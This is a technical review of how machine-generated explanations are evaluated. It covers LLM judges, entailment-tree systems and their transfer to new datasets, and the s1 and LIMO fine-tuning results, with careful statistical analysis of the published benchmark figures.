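Human rating is slow, so many developers now use a language model to judge explanations. The RDTE study tested GPT-4 in this role on science questions. GPT-4 accepted 90% of the steps that experts had passed, but experts had passed only 55% of the steps it accepted. A much smaller model trained on GPT-4's labels was stricter. It accepted 57% of the steps that experts had passed, and experts had passed 68% of the steps it accepted. The study also used GPT-4 to score complete trees by their weakest step. Trees scored higher when models trained on GPT-4's labels had filtered the steps, but this result is partly circular because GPT-4 also assigned the scores.

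Later studies report fairly high agreement between models and people. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter judge model checked whether solutions met specific requirements and agreed with two human annotators on 89.3% of 664 items, with a kappa of 0.76. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) reports 78% agreement between GPT-4o-mini and ten annotators on broader ratings of reasoning quality. The tasks differ, but the results fit RDTE's lesson that narrow questions are easier to judge consistently.

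But average agreement can hide a serious weakness. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave models mathematics solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning. They introduced the flaws by omitting a premise from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step or arguing in a circle. GPT-5 flagged only 51.6% of these solutions as flawed, while Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, flagged 83.4%. All nine correctly judged at least 90% of the sound solutions and at least 97% of those in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

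In one case, the problem was to find how many of 60 toy vehicles were trucks, and the solution's answer of 20 was based on invented principles such as the "Law of Categorical Consistency". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation that it did not contain. Sun and colleagues found that models often work out the answer themselves and then look for it in the solution. To test whether the answer influences the verdict, they replaced open-weight models' internal representation of a correct answer with that of a wrong one, and many verdicts flipped.

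The 195 people in the study caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions, though they graded only the easier problems. They were close to chance when a step was missing, and the models also struggled with these cases. Missing premises are common in science explanations, so human ratings are also an imperfect standard.

This weakness matters for entailment trees because developers usually supply the right answer, so a judge will see most bad explanations next to a true hypothesis. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) found a similar pattern in students' work. Fine-tuned T5 and BERT models detected at least 98% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers but fewer than 58% of those behind correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash detected 83.6% of the misconceptions behind correct answers and accepted 94.0% of sound reasoning.

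Judging steps one at a time, without the final answer, may help. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) used a program to check models' proofs in formal logic and found that models often write invalid steps that they reject when shown the same inference in isolation. Checking with a program avoids unreliable judges, but it works only for reasoning in a formal language.

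### Choosing a measure

| What a developer wants to know | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system recognise a valid explanation? | Ranking, with P@1 or NDCG | Does not test writing |
| Can it rebuild annotated trees from supplied facts? | Tree matching | Rejects valid alternatives, unevenly across systems |
| Would a careful reader accept what it writes? | Human rating of facts, steps and the whole | Slow, and depends on the instructions |
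| Does it choose the right answer? | Answer accuracy | Says nothing about the explanation |

Human rating is usually the best choice for written explanations on a new dataset, where there may be no annotated trees to match. With 100 rated explanations, the 95% interval is at most about ten points either way. If that is too wide, a developer can have a model judge many more and use the human ratings to correct for its errors:

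valid share = (share accepted − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the share of invalid explanations the judge accepts, and b is the share of valid ones it accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a system's explanations. With Gemini 3 Flash's error rates on student work (a = 0.164, b = 0.94), the valid share is about 56%. With GPT-5's rate of accepting flawed mathematics (a = 0.484) and an assumed b of 0.95, the valid share is about 25%. These rates come from other tasks and particular kinds of flaw, so the developer needs to measure a and b on human-rated explanations from the target dataset.

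## Results of transfer from entailment trees

Seven papers published between 2020 and 2024 report how systems trained on eQASC or EntailmentBank performed on other datasets, where they had to rank chains, write trees or choose answers. The systems beat chance in almost every test that has a known chance level. However, on eQASC, no system trained on entailment trees put a valid chain first more often than the search engine that found the candidate chains.

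### Classifiers trained on labelled chains

Jhamtani and Clark trained two BERT classifiers on the 80,449 chains in eQASC's training set, together with the explanations that came with QASC. One classifier read each chain as written. For the other, a program first replaced noun phrases that appeared in more than one sentence with variables, so that "static electricity can cause sparks" became "X can cause Y". Neither classifier had any further training before its test on eOBQA.

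| Ranking method | P@1 on eOBQA | Questions right, of 79 | AUC on eOBQA | AUC on eQASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | 0.70 | 55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Classifier, full wording | 0.85 | 67 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Classifier, variables | 0.89 | 70 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

AUC is the probability that a method scores a random valid chain above a random invalid one. It uses more data than P@1 because it includes all 998 eOBQA chains, even those for questions with no valid chain. Both classifiers have about the same AUC on eOBQA as on eQASC. AUC puts the retrieval baseline at a disadvantage, because search scores depend on the words in the query and are hard to compare across questions.

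The classifiers' lead over retrieval on eOBQA is probably real. Jhamtani and Clark published only totals, but these limit the possible results of a paired test. Retrieval was wrong on 24 questions and the full-wording classifier on 12. The evidence for the classifier is weakest if the two methods had no errors in common, which would mean that only the classifier was right on 24 questions and only retrieval was right on 12. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. For the classifier with variables, the weakest case is a split of 24 to 9, which would happen about 1% of the time. Both methods probably got some of the same questions wrong, which would make the evidence stronger.

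The classifier with variables got three more questions right than the other classifier, a difference too small to rank them. This result does show that a classifier can transfer without seeing the nouns that link the sentences.

These results cover transfer between two similar datasets. The chains in eOBQA and eQASC come from the same 17 million sentences, the same search method and the same labelling instructions, so only the questions are new. The training set was also large, so the experiment shows that judgements about two-fact chains carry over to new questions, but not that a few annotated explanations are enough for this transfer.

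### Writing trees for new questions

Dalvi and colleagues tested EntailmentWriter on eQASC after training it on only 1,313 trees. They gave the model a hypothesis and ten retrieved sentences, then compared the tree it wrote with the most similar valid chain. Leaf F1 was 67% and Overall AllCorrect was 26%. Two facts picked at random from the ten would form a chain labelled valid about 7% of the time, so some of the model's ability to choose facts transferred.

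The 26% on eQASC is almost the same as the model's 25.6% on Task 2, but the eQASC trees all have one step. On EntailmentBank's one-step trees, the model matched 79%, even though it had more facts to choose from. The test itself probably explains part of this drop of more than 50 points, because EntailmentWriter may have found valid pairs that nobody had judged. The rougher sentences in eQASC may explain another part.

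The two scores also suggest that some trees were the wrong size. If every tree had used exactly two facts, a wrong tree could have had a leaf F1 of at most 0.5 and the overall figure could have been at most 63% (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5), but the reported figure was 67%. EntailmentWriter had learned from trees with an average of 3.2 steps, so it probably added steps where one was enough.

The test on Challenge300 was more ambitious, because the questions covered several domains and the model had to write every fact. Dalvi and colleagues trained a separate version of EntailmentWriter that received only a question and its answer. They judged a random sample of its trees and found about 35% valid and informative. About a quarter of the rest were valid but mostly repeated the question and answer, leaving roughly half of the sample invalid.

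One of the better trees explains why cheese won't melt in a fridge:

1. Something put in a cold place will remain cold, and a refrigerator is used for cooling things. Therefore, something put in a refrigerator will remain cold.
2. Cheese is put in the fridge. Therefore, given step 1, the cheese will remain cold.
3. Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures. Therefore, given step 2, the cheese will not melt.

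This three-step explanation is on a topic that is not typical of school science exams, and no ranking test could have produced it. But the experiment had no comparison system. T5 was pretrained on a large amount of general text, so without results from a version that was never trained on EntailmentBank, we cannot tell how much of the 35% came from the trees. Dalvi and colleagues also do not give the sample size, so the figure has no confidence interval.

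### Ranking scores beside retrieval and chance

The METGEN paper introduced the ranking test for systems trained on EntailmentBank, and Chen and colleagues extended it to FAME, GPT-4 and SEER. Their table compares these systems only with each other. The table below adds a random order, the retrieval baseline and the eQASC classifiers.

This comparison is reconstructed from two papers that use slightly different filters. The figures for the six systems at the bottom are from Chen and colleagues. Those for retrieval and the classifiers are from Jhamtani and Clark, converted where necessary to cover only answerable questions. "About" marks a converted or calculated value. All scores are percentages.

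| Ranking method | eQASC P@1 | eOBQA P@1 | eQASC NDCG | eOBQA NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 32 | about 60 | about 59 to 66 | about 85 |
| Retrieval baseline | about 62 | 70 | about 79 | about 89 |
| eQASC classifier, full wording | about 72 (home) | 85 | about 86 (home) | about 94 |
| eQASC classifier, variables | about 71 (home) | 89 | about 84 (home) | about 96 |
| EntailmentWriter | 52.48 | 69.07 | 73.14 | 89.05 |
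| EntailmentWriter, one step at a time | 52.56 | 72.15 | 73.28 | 90.19 |
| METGEN | 55.81 | 74.89 | 74.19 | 90.50 |
| FAME | 53.36 | 73.09 | 79.64 | 89.32 |
| GPT-4 | 54.00 | 85.36 | 88.82 | 91.19 |
| SEER | 60.33 | 77.50 | 89.76 | 94.62 |

On eQASC, all six systems are at least 20 points above chance in P@1, so they have clearly learned something that transfers. But none reaches the retrieval baseline's P@1. EntailmentWriter is about nine points below it and METGEN about six. SEER effectively ties with it, since the converted retrieval figure is uncertain by a point or two and SEER's score by about four. A developer showing users one explanation per question would have done at least as well by taking the search engine's first result. GPT-4 and SEER beat retrieval on NDCG by about ten points, but their NDCG values look too high for their P@1, and Chen and colleagues may have calculated them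 differently.

The search engine has an advantage in this comparison because it ranks chains by how well their words match the question, using scores that the trained systems are not given. Combining these scores with a trained system might work better than either alone, but neither paper tested this.

Flaws in the eQASC labels may also lower the systems' scores. A chain can count as invalid when one of its facts is enough by itself, and automatic rewriting garbled some of the hypotheses. GPT-4's results make this more plausible, because it was the best of the six on eOBQA but got only 54% on eQASC, about the same as systems built on T5-large. GPT-4 seems unlikely to be so much worse at judging short science explanations in one dataset than in another with the same kind of chains, although eQASC's longer lists do make its task harder.

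GPT-4's eQASC score of 54.00% could also come from a small sample, since it is exactly 27 out of 50. Chen and colleagues used samples of 50 questions on STREET to limit the cost of GPT-4. If they did the same on eQASC, the 95% interval would be about 14 points either way. However, GPT-4's eOBQA score does not fit a sample of 50, so they may not have used one on eQASC either.

On eOBQA, most of the systems have a small lead over retrieval. The next table converts each P@1 to the nearest whole number of questions and gives the range of p-values that a paired test could produce. The lowest p-value assumes that the system was right wherever retrieval was right, and the highest assumes that the two never failed on the same question.

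| System | Questions right, of 79 | Lead over retrieval | Possible p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 55 | 0 | 1 |
| EntailmentWriter, one step at a time | 57 | 2 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| FAME | 58 | 3 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| METGEN | 59 | 4 | 0.13 to 0.65 |
| SEER | 61 | 6 | 0.03 to 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 12 | below 0.001 to 0.07 |

METGEN's lead of four questions cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, regardless of which questions each method got right. SEER's lead could be significant only if the two methods failed on nearly the same questions. Only GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned on EntailmentBank, has a large lead.

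The eQASC classifiers answered 67 and 70 questions correctly on eOBQA, more than any system fine-tuned on entailment trees. They use a model with about 110 million parameters, one-seventh the size of T5-large. On this test, many simple labels of the right kind were more useful than 1,313 detailed trees, partly because the classifiers had been trained on the same task with sentences from the same corpus, whereas both the format and the questions were new to the tree systems.

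### An unexplained discrepancy in the eOBQA scores

For two candidates, NDCG can be calculated from P@1. The NDCG scores of four of the six systems roughly match the calculated values, but those of GPT-4 and SEER do not.

| System | P@1 | NDCG implied by P@1 | NDCG published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 69.07 | 88.6 | 89.05 | +0.5 |
| EntailmentWriter, one step at a time | 72.15 | 89.7 | 90.19 | +0.5 |
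| METGEN | 74.89 | 90.7 | 90.50 | −0.2 |
| FAME | 73.09 | 90.1 | 89.32 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 85.36 | 94.6 | 91.19 | −3.4 |
| SEER | 77.50 | 91.7 | 94.62 | +2.9 |

If the NDCG values of GPT-4 and SEER were swapped, GPT-4 would fit almost exactly and SEER would be half a point off. A copying error would explain that, but Chen and colleagues could also have scored the two systems on different questions, treated ties differently, or given them different numbers of candidates. Explaining the discrepancy would require the original outputs.

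In the published table, SEER has the best NDCG on eOBQA even though GPT-4 has a much higher P@1. These results are inconsistent, because with two candidates per question, the system with the higher P@1 must also have the higher NDCG. GPT-4 leads SEER by about six questions in the P@1 column, which is more reliable.

### Choosing answers on new datasets

Hong and colleagues tested FAME's ability to answer questions rather than rank explanations. FAME built a tree for each option and chose the option whose tree scored best. They ran it on WorldTreeQA and OpenBookQA without further fine-tuning, and compared it with two systems of the same size, a small version of Entailer and NELLIE. NELLIE works backwards from a hypothesis using a collection of facts and hand-labelled inference templates. *Entailer* separately reports results for the full 11-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage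 of correct answers.

| System | EntailmentBank questions (home) | WorldTreeQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE, T5-large | 43.7 | 38.3 | – | – |
| Entailer, T5-large | 53.1 | 50.7 | 45.6 | – |
| FAME, T5-large | 67.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 | – |
| Entailer, 11 billion parameters | – | – | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| The same 11-billion model, answering directly | – | – | 75.2 | 74.1 |

Guessing would score about 25% on most of these questions and 50% on QuaRTz, whose questions have two options.

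FAME scored 5.6 points lower on WorldTreeQA than on the test set from the dataset it was trained on. That test set has only 340 questions, so the difference is about the largest that chance alone could plausibly produce. A small drop is expected because both datasets have the same kind of exam questions and FAME could search the same kind of facts. The result is therefore closer to an ordinary test on held-out questions than to a test of transfer.

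FAME scored 20.5 points lower on OpenBookQA than on the dataset it was trained on, and its lead over the small Entailer shrank from 14 points to one, or five questions out of 500. This is probably because FAME couldn't retrieve all the facts it needed. Hong and colleagues used the facts that come with each dataset, but OpenBookQA's writers deliberately combined those facts with common knowledge that the collection leaves out. Entailer can write the missing facts itself. Testing FAME with a larger corpus would show whether this explanation is right.

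Model size mattered far more than design. On OpenBookQA, the full Entailer scored about 30 points higher than the small one and about 29 higher than FAME. The two Entailer figures come from different papers and may reflect different settings, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The proofs did not make the full Entailer more accurate. The same trained model scored just as well on OpenBookQA when it judged whether each option was true without a proof. On QuaRTz, it scored 1.3 points higher with proofs, a difference of about seven questions out of 557. Allowing proofs up to three steps deep, instead of one, made no significant difference either. The 75% score is therefore evidence that the model contained a lot of knowledge relevant to the new questions, but not that its answers depended on the reasoning in its proofs.

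Direct and proof-based answers scored the same on OpenBookQA but were not right on all the same questions. The developers found 51 questions where the direct answer was right and the proof-based answer was wrong. If they used the version that scored 75.2%, the equal totals mean that only the proof-based answer was right on another 51. Proofs would then have changed whether the answer was right on about a fifth of the questions, helping as often as they hurt.

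Proofs seem to help when the model has low confidence in the hypothesis but high confidence in its premises, as with the hypothesis that a suit of armor conducts electricity. They help less when a question mainly requires recalling a fact, such as which planet is the largest.

The developers sorted the 51 failures by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 33% | Plants are forced to grow closer together as water decreases |
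| Faulty question | 20% | More than one option is correct |
| Near-repetition of the hypothesis | 20% | A premise restates the hypothesis in other words |
| Invalid inference | 10% | Old leaves fall in autumn, and new leaves begin to grow, so new leaves begin to grow in autumn |
| Reasoning backwards from an effect | 9% | Cooking requires heat, and fire can heat things, so cooking requires a fire |
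| Ignored exception | 8% | Seeds are often inside fruits, and a strawberry is a fruit, so seeds are often inside a strawberry |

Faulty reasoning, including repetition, caused nearly half of these failures, and false premises caused a third. A larger pretrained model would probably make fewer factual errors, but it might still accept a step that has the right form and fails in the particular case, as in the strawberry example.

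### How people rated Entailer's proofs

*Entailer* also reports human ratings of proofs on OpenBookQA, which makes it the best evidence about the quality of written explanations on a new dataset. For the correct answers to 100 questions, six annotators compared one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system from the same institute. They did not know that the explanations came from different systems.

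The annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in more than 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. They rated about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and were unsure about nearly all the others. Overall, they preferred Entailer's explanation 57% of the time and Macaw's 23%.

Entailer's result is encouraging, but comparing it with Macaw is a weak way to measure what the entailment trees contributed. The two systems were trained on different data, and Entailer also filtered its proofs for false premises and bad inferences. Its developers considered a comparison with an unfiltered version but decided it would be uninformative, since removing the filters would obviously make the proofs worse. A comparison with a version not trained on EntailmentBank would have been more useful for measuring transfer.

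The ratings also cover only the easiest cases, in which the answer was correct and the proof had one step. When Entailer could use up to three levels on OpenBookQA, 338 of its 500 proofs had more than one step. Each added step is another chance for error, so a smaller share of these proofs was probably sound.

### Do the proposed explanations hold up?

METGEN's developers suggested that training the controller to rank steps helped it generalise. Chen and colleagues attributed SEER's results to learning the dependencies between steps from returns that follow the tree's structure. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but neither team tested its explanation on a new dataset.

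METGEN scored 3.3 points higher than the step-by-step EntailmentWriter on eQASC, or about 22 questions, and got two more questions right on eOBQA. Both leads are below the rough thresholds of four points for eQASC and ten points for eOBQA. If the leads are real, the ranking loss is only one possible cause, because METGEN also had synthetic training data, step-type labels and a separate controller.

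The test may also favour METGEN, because its controller learned to score pairs of facts against each other, as the ranking test requires, while EntailmentWriter learned to write trees. METGEN could therefore do better on this test without being better at telling whether a conclusion follows.

SEER has a more convincing lead, scoring 4.5 points more than METGEN on eQASC, or about 31 questions. But every chain in eQASC and eOBQA has a single step, so these tests contain no dependencies between steps for SEER to capture. The tree-shaped returns could still have helped indirectly, by making SEER better at choosing individual steps during training, but reinforcement learning of any kind might have done the same.

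Chen and colleagues' ablation study removes the reinforcement learning, the tree-shaped returns and the milder penalty for unused steps, one at a time, but tests the resulting models only on Task 3 of EntailmentBank. Running these already trained models on eQASC would show whether the tree-shaped returns matter for transfer.

The evidence for FAME has the same gap. Hong and colleagues compared planning with simpler ways of choosing actions only on the home dataset's development questions, not on OpenBookQA, where FAME's lead over Entailer almost disappeared.

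### Where the work went after 2024

The last system in this line appears to be HiSCG, which Wang, Feng and Xu presented in September 2024 in *Integrating Hierarchical Semantic into Iterative Generation Model for Entailment Tree Explanation*. They were motivated by a weakness in choosing facts by their similarity to the hypothesis, which is that distractors can score higher than necessary facts. In their example, the hypothesis is that gravity causes Mars to orbit the sun, and the necessary fact that gravity causes orbits has a similarity of 0.69. Two distractors score higher: that the sun is at the centre of the solar system (0.71), and that all planets orbit the sun in the same direction (0.73).

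HiSCG represents each sentence as a list of numbers and is trained so that adding the lists for two premises gives roughly the list for their conclusion. The list for a fact deep in a tree can then be close to the list for the hypothesis, even if the two sentences share few words. Wang and colleagues report that HiSCG generalises better than earlier systems to two datasets outside EntailmentBank. Like METGEN, HiSCG also learned from synthetic examples made from Wikipedia, so comparing it with EntailmentWriter would again not separate the effects of design and training data.

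No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report P@1 or NDCG on eQASC or eOBQA for a system trained on EntailmentBank. The GPT-4 version in Chen and colleagues' table dates from November 2023, and current models would probably do better, at least on eOBQA. On eQASC, a very high score would be hard to interpret because the crowdworkers disagreed with each other.

Researchers still use EntailmentBank, but mostly as a test or a source of examples. *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs* (2024) has large language models build proofs for EntailmentBank questions and leaves out those that need only one step, whereas the transfer tests on eQASC and eOBQA used only one-step explanations. *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) applies the tree format to a different problem. Its system starts from a question without an answer,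 builds a tree with a placeholder at the root, and fills in the answer afterwards.

*Bonsai* (2025) uses EntailmentBank as the new dataset. The Bonsai system was not trained on it, so its developers could draw their 1,000 test questions from both EntailmentBank's training and test sets. They also tested the system on questions about television clips. On EntailmentBank, Bonsai answered more accurately than similar systems that show their reasoning. It attaches probabilities to its conclusions and does not guarantee that each step is an entailment, and its developers acknowledge that a system with that guarantee may be preferable for questions like EntailmentBank's.

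## Language models fine-tuned on about a thousand traces

In early 2025, two research groups found that fine-tuning a large language model on about a thousand reasoning traces made it much better at exam problems. EntailmentBank has about as many training trees, but the new traces were much longer, language models wrote many of them, and the benchmarks scored only the final answer.

### How s1 selected its traces

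*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from one collection of mathematics problems. The rest included questions from science olympiads, the SAT and LSAT, and a Stanford doctoral examination in probability. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for every question. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

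They then reduced the set in three stages:

1. Quality. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. They took 384 questions from sources they trusted straight into the final set.
2. Difficulty. They removed every question that either of two smaller or equal-sized Qwen2.5 models could answer, which left 24,496.
3. Diversity. They sorted the questions by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favouring long traces. They stopped at 1,000 questions from 50 subjects.

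The 15 largest subjects contain 616 questions and about 3.1 million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 5,000 per example. An automatic grader judged 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

The base model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The tests were AIME24 (the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 doctoral-level science questions).

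| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1.1 | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| R1-Distill-32B (800,000 traces) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons. When the model tries to stop, the program blocks the stop marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. The s1.1 model was fine-tuned on the same 1,000 questions, with new traces by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1 models that also use majority voting, which selects the most common answer from many attempts at the same question. Neither budget forcing nor majority voting changes what the model learned from the traces, so the second row is the fairest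 measure of the fine-tuning.

Training on all 59,000 traces took 394 processor hours instead of 7 and gave almost the same scores: 53.3, 92.8 and 58.1. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that the 1,000 traces activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise describes the ability as latent in the pretrained weights. The result fits that explanation, but R1-Distill-32B's lead on AIME24 suggests that a much larger set of traces can still improve results.

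As with the entailment trees, the figure of 1,000 training examples understates the work involved, because Gemini first had to write the 59,000 traces from which the best 1,000 were chosen. A model trained on 1,000 traces chosen at random scored 36.7% on AIME24, solving four fewer problems than a model trained on the selected set.

### LIMO and its Chinese examinations

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on 817 mathematics problems in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions of candidates and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve, and sampled across topics.

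The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1. Ye and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong answers and studied the rest to see what made a good one. They used both fixed rules and a language model to select solutions, favouring those that explained difficult steps in detail and often checked intermediate results.

The evaluation covered three benchmarks similar to the model's training data and seven that differed from it. Four of the seven were in Chinese, although the training set had no Chinese problems.

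| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (similar to training) | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| MATH500 (similar) | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| AMC23, a US school competition (similar) | 64.0 | 92.0 |
| OlympiadBench, other competitions | 45.3 | 66.8 |
| CHMath, a Chinese school competition | 27.3 | 75.4 |
| Gaokao, Chinese college entrance | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| Kaoyan, Chinese graduate entrance | 48.2 | 73.4 |
| GradeSchool, elementary mathematics in Chinese | 56.7 | 76.2 |
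| Minerva, undergraduate science and mathematics | 41.2 | 44.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0 | 66.7 |

The average gain was 28 points on the three similar tests and 21 on the other seven, so most of the improvement carried over. Ye and colleagues report a larger gain of 40.5 points across all ten tests, but that figure compares LIMO with a model trained on 100,000 ordinary mathematics solutions, and that training had lowered the base model's scores. LIMO's gain over the base model was 22.9 points.

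GPQA is a better test of transfer for LIMO than for s1, because the s1 training set included questions on biology, quantum theory and electromagnetism. LIMO was trained only on mathematics, yet it correctly answered about 37 more of the 198 science questions after fine-tuning. Its small gain on Minerva, which also includes science, is a reason for caution about how well it transfers.

Ye and colleagues also trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0 on AIME24 and about 60 on MATH500. Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code, so the older model's low scores support the view that training on the traces builds on knowledge from pretraining. But we can't tell how much fine-tuning improved the older model without its scores from before fine-tuning.

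### A different transfer test

| | Entailment-tree systems | s1 and LIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Training traces | 1,313 | 1,000 and 817 |
| Who wrote them | Trained annotators | Mostly language models |
| Length of a trace | 3.2 short steps on average | Thousands of tokens |
| Base model | Usually T5, 0.8 or 11 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Target | Science questions and candidate chains | Mathematics and science examinations |
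| What earns credit | A valid chain, a matching tree or a correct answer | A correct final answer |

The benchmarks score s1 and LIMO only on their final answers, not on their traces. ChatGPT's results on school science showed that correct answers can come with invalid explanations. Lucky guesses are rare on AIME, though, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

The base model also had far more knowledge of the target subjects than T5. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve about four in five MATH500 problems before fine-tuning on the selected traces. Ye and colleagues point out that Llama 3, another model of the period, was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical text, about twice as much as Llama 2's training text on all subjects. New examination questions are therefore new problems in a subject the model has already been trained on, and they may not even be new if the pretraining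 text included them.

### What 30 problems can show

s1's AIME24 score of 50.0 means 15 correct answers out of 30. Its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, so the simple 95% interval is 32% to 68%. The Wilson interval is 33% to 67%, which overlaps with the base model's interval of 14% to 44%, based on 8 correct answers.

A paired test would be more informative. If s1 solved every problem the base model solved plus seven more, two equally good models would produce a result at least this uneven about 2% of the time. If the two models solved entirely different problems, the figure would be 21%. The first case is probably closer to the truth, but AIME24 alone is weak evidence for the gain.

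The larger tests provide better evidence. On MATH500, s1 solved 43 more problems than the base model, a lead of about five standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. On GPQA, it answered 15 more questions correctly, a lead of about two standard errors.

Muennighoff and colleagues report paired intervals for their comparisons of training sets. On AIME24, the interval for the model trained on all 59,000 traces runs from 13 points worse than s1 to 20 points better. The finding that the other 58,000 traces add little therefore rests mainly on MATH500, where the interval is about 2.5 points either way.

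Ye and colleagues gave LIMO 16 attempts at each AIME24 problem and averaged the results, which reduces prediction noise but not the data noise from having only 30 problems.

### Seeds, settings and machines

Prediction noise arises mainly because language models usually choose each token partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this noise in nine models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. The researchers ran each model 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices, and then changed other settings.

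| What they changed | Largest reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed | About 15 points on AIME24 |
| Temperature, which controls how random the choices are | About 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens | About 8 points |
| Computer cluster | About 8 points on AIME24 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points for s1.1-7B on AIME24 (22.2 against 17.7) |

Limits on output length also lowered scores when they cut off a solution before its answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and reporting the standard deviation next to the mean.

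Even with random sampling turned off, Muennighoff and colleagues found that changing the number of questions processed together could change the score. Two outputs could match for thousands of tokens, differ in one, and end with different answers. Published scores for the same model also vary. Two tables in *s1* give R1-Distill-32B 72.6 and 58.3 on AIME24, a difference of about four problems. The base model shared by the two papers scored 26.7 in one and 16.5 in the other. A gain is therefore only meaningful when the same team measured both models in the same way.

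Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for s1.1-7B and its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with ten seeds each for the two AIME tests and three for the others.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 12.3 | 19.0 |
| AIME25 | 7.3 | 21.0 |
| MATH500 | 77.1 | 80.8 |
| Minerva | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 48.2 |

The gains persisted, including on AIME25, an exam held after Muennighoff and colleagues had collected their questions. A thousand traces seem to help a larger model more, since the 32-billion-parameter version gained 30 points on AIME24 and the 7-billion-parameter version gained only about 7.

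### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models on three groups of benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (such as coding, planning, science and medical examinations), and what they call non-reasoning (including following instructions and answering questions about a passage).

They summarise transfer in an index. For each benchmark, they calculate the relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score, and average these gains within each group. The index is then

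Transferability Index = 100 × (average gain in the other group) / (average gain in mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its other reasoning scores by 10%, its index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means the model became worse at the other tasks.

| Model | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | −25.3 | −166.3 |
| s1.1-32B | 13.4 | −36.8 |
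| LIMO-32B | 16.8 | −6.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B (reinforcement learning) | 15.8 | −6.8 |

The two larger models trained on small sets of traces also improved somewhat on other reasoning tasks, but got worse at ordinary tasks. The smaller s1.1 got worse at both. A good score on a new mathematics examination is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved in general.

The index has a serious weakness, because it can be very large for a model that barely improves at mathematics. One model that Huan and colleagues trained has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning. Its average mathematics score rose by less than five points, while its score on ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice planning questions, rose from 10.7 to 69.3. A score of 10.7 is low for multiple choice, so some of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

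### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The s1 and LIMO models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given traces. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model's own solutions, usually when the answer is correct. Huan and colleagues argue that the choice between these methods largely determines whether mathematical training transfers.

Their survey of existing models can't settle the question. All five reinforcement-learning models in their main comparison started from base models without instruction training, while seven of the nine supervised models started from instruction-trained ones. The supervised models could therefore lose more ability on tasks such as following instructions. LIMO and DAPO-Qwen-32B also have almost the same index values, despite their different training methods.

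Huan and colleagues avoided the first problem with a controlled experiment. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one using traces from a larger Qwen model and the other using rewards for correct answers. The table shows average accuracy for each group of four benchmarks.

| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
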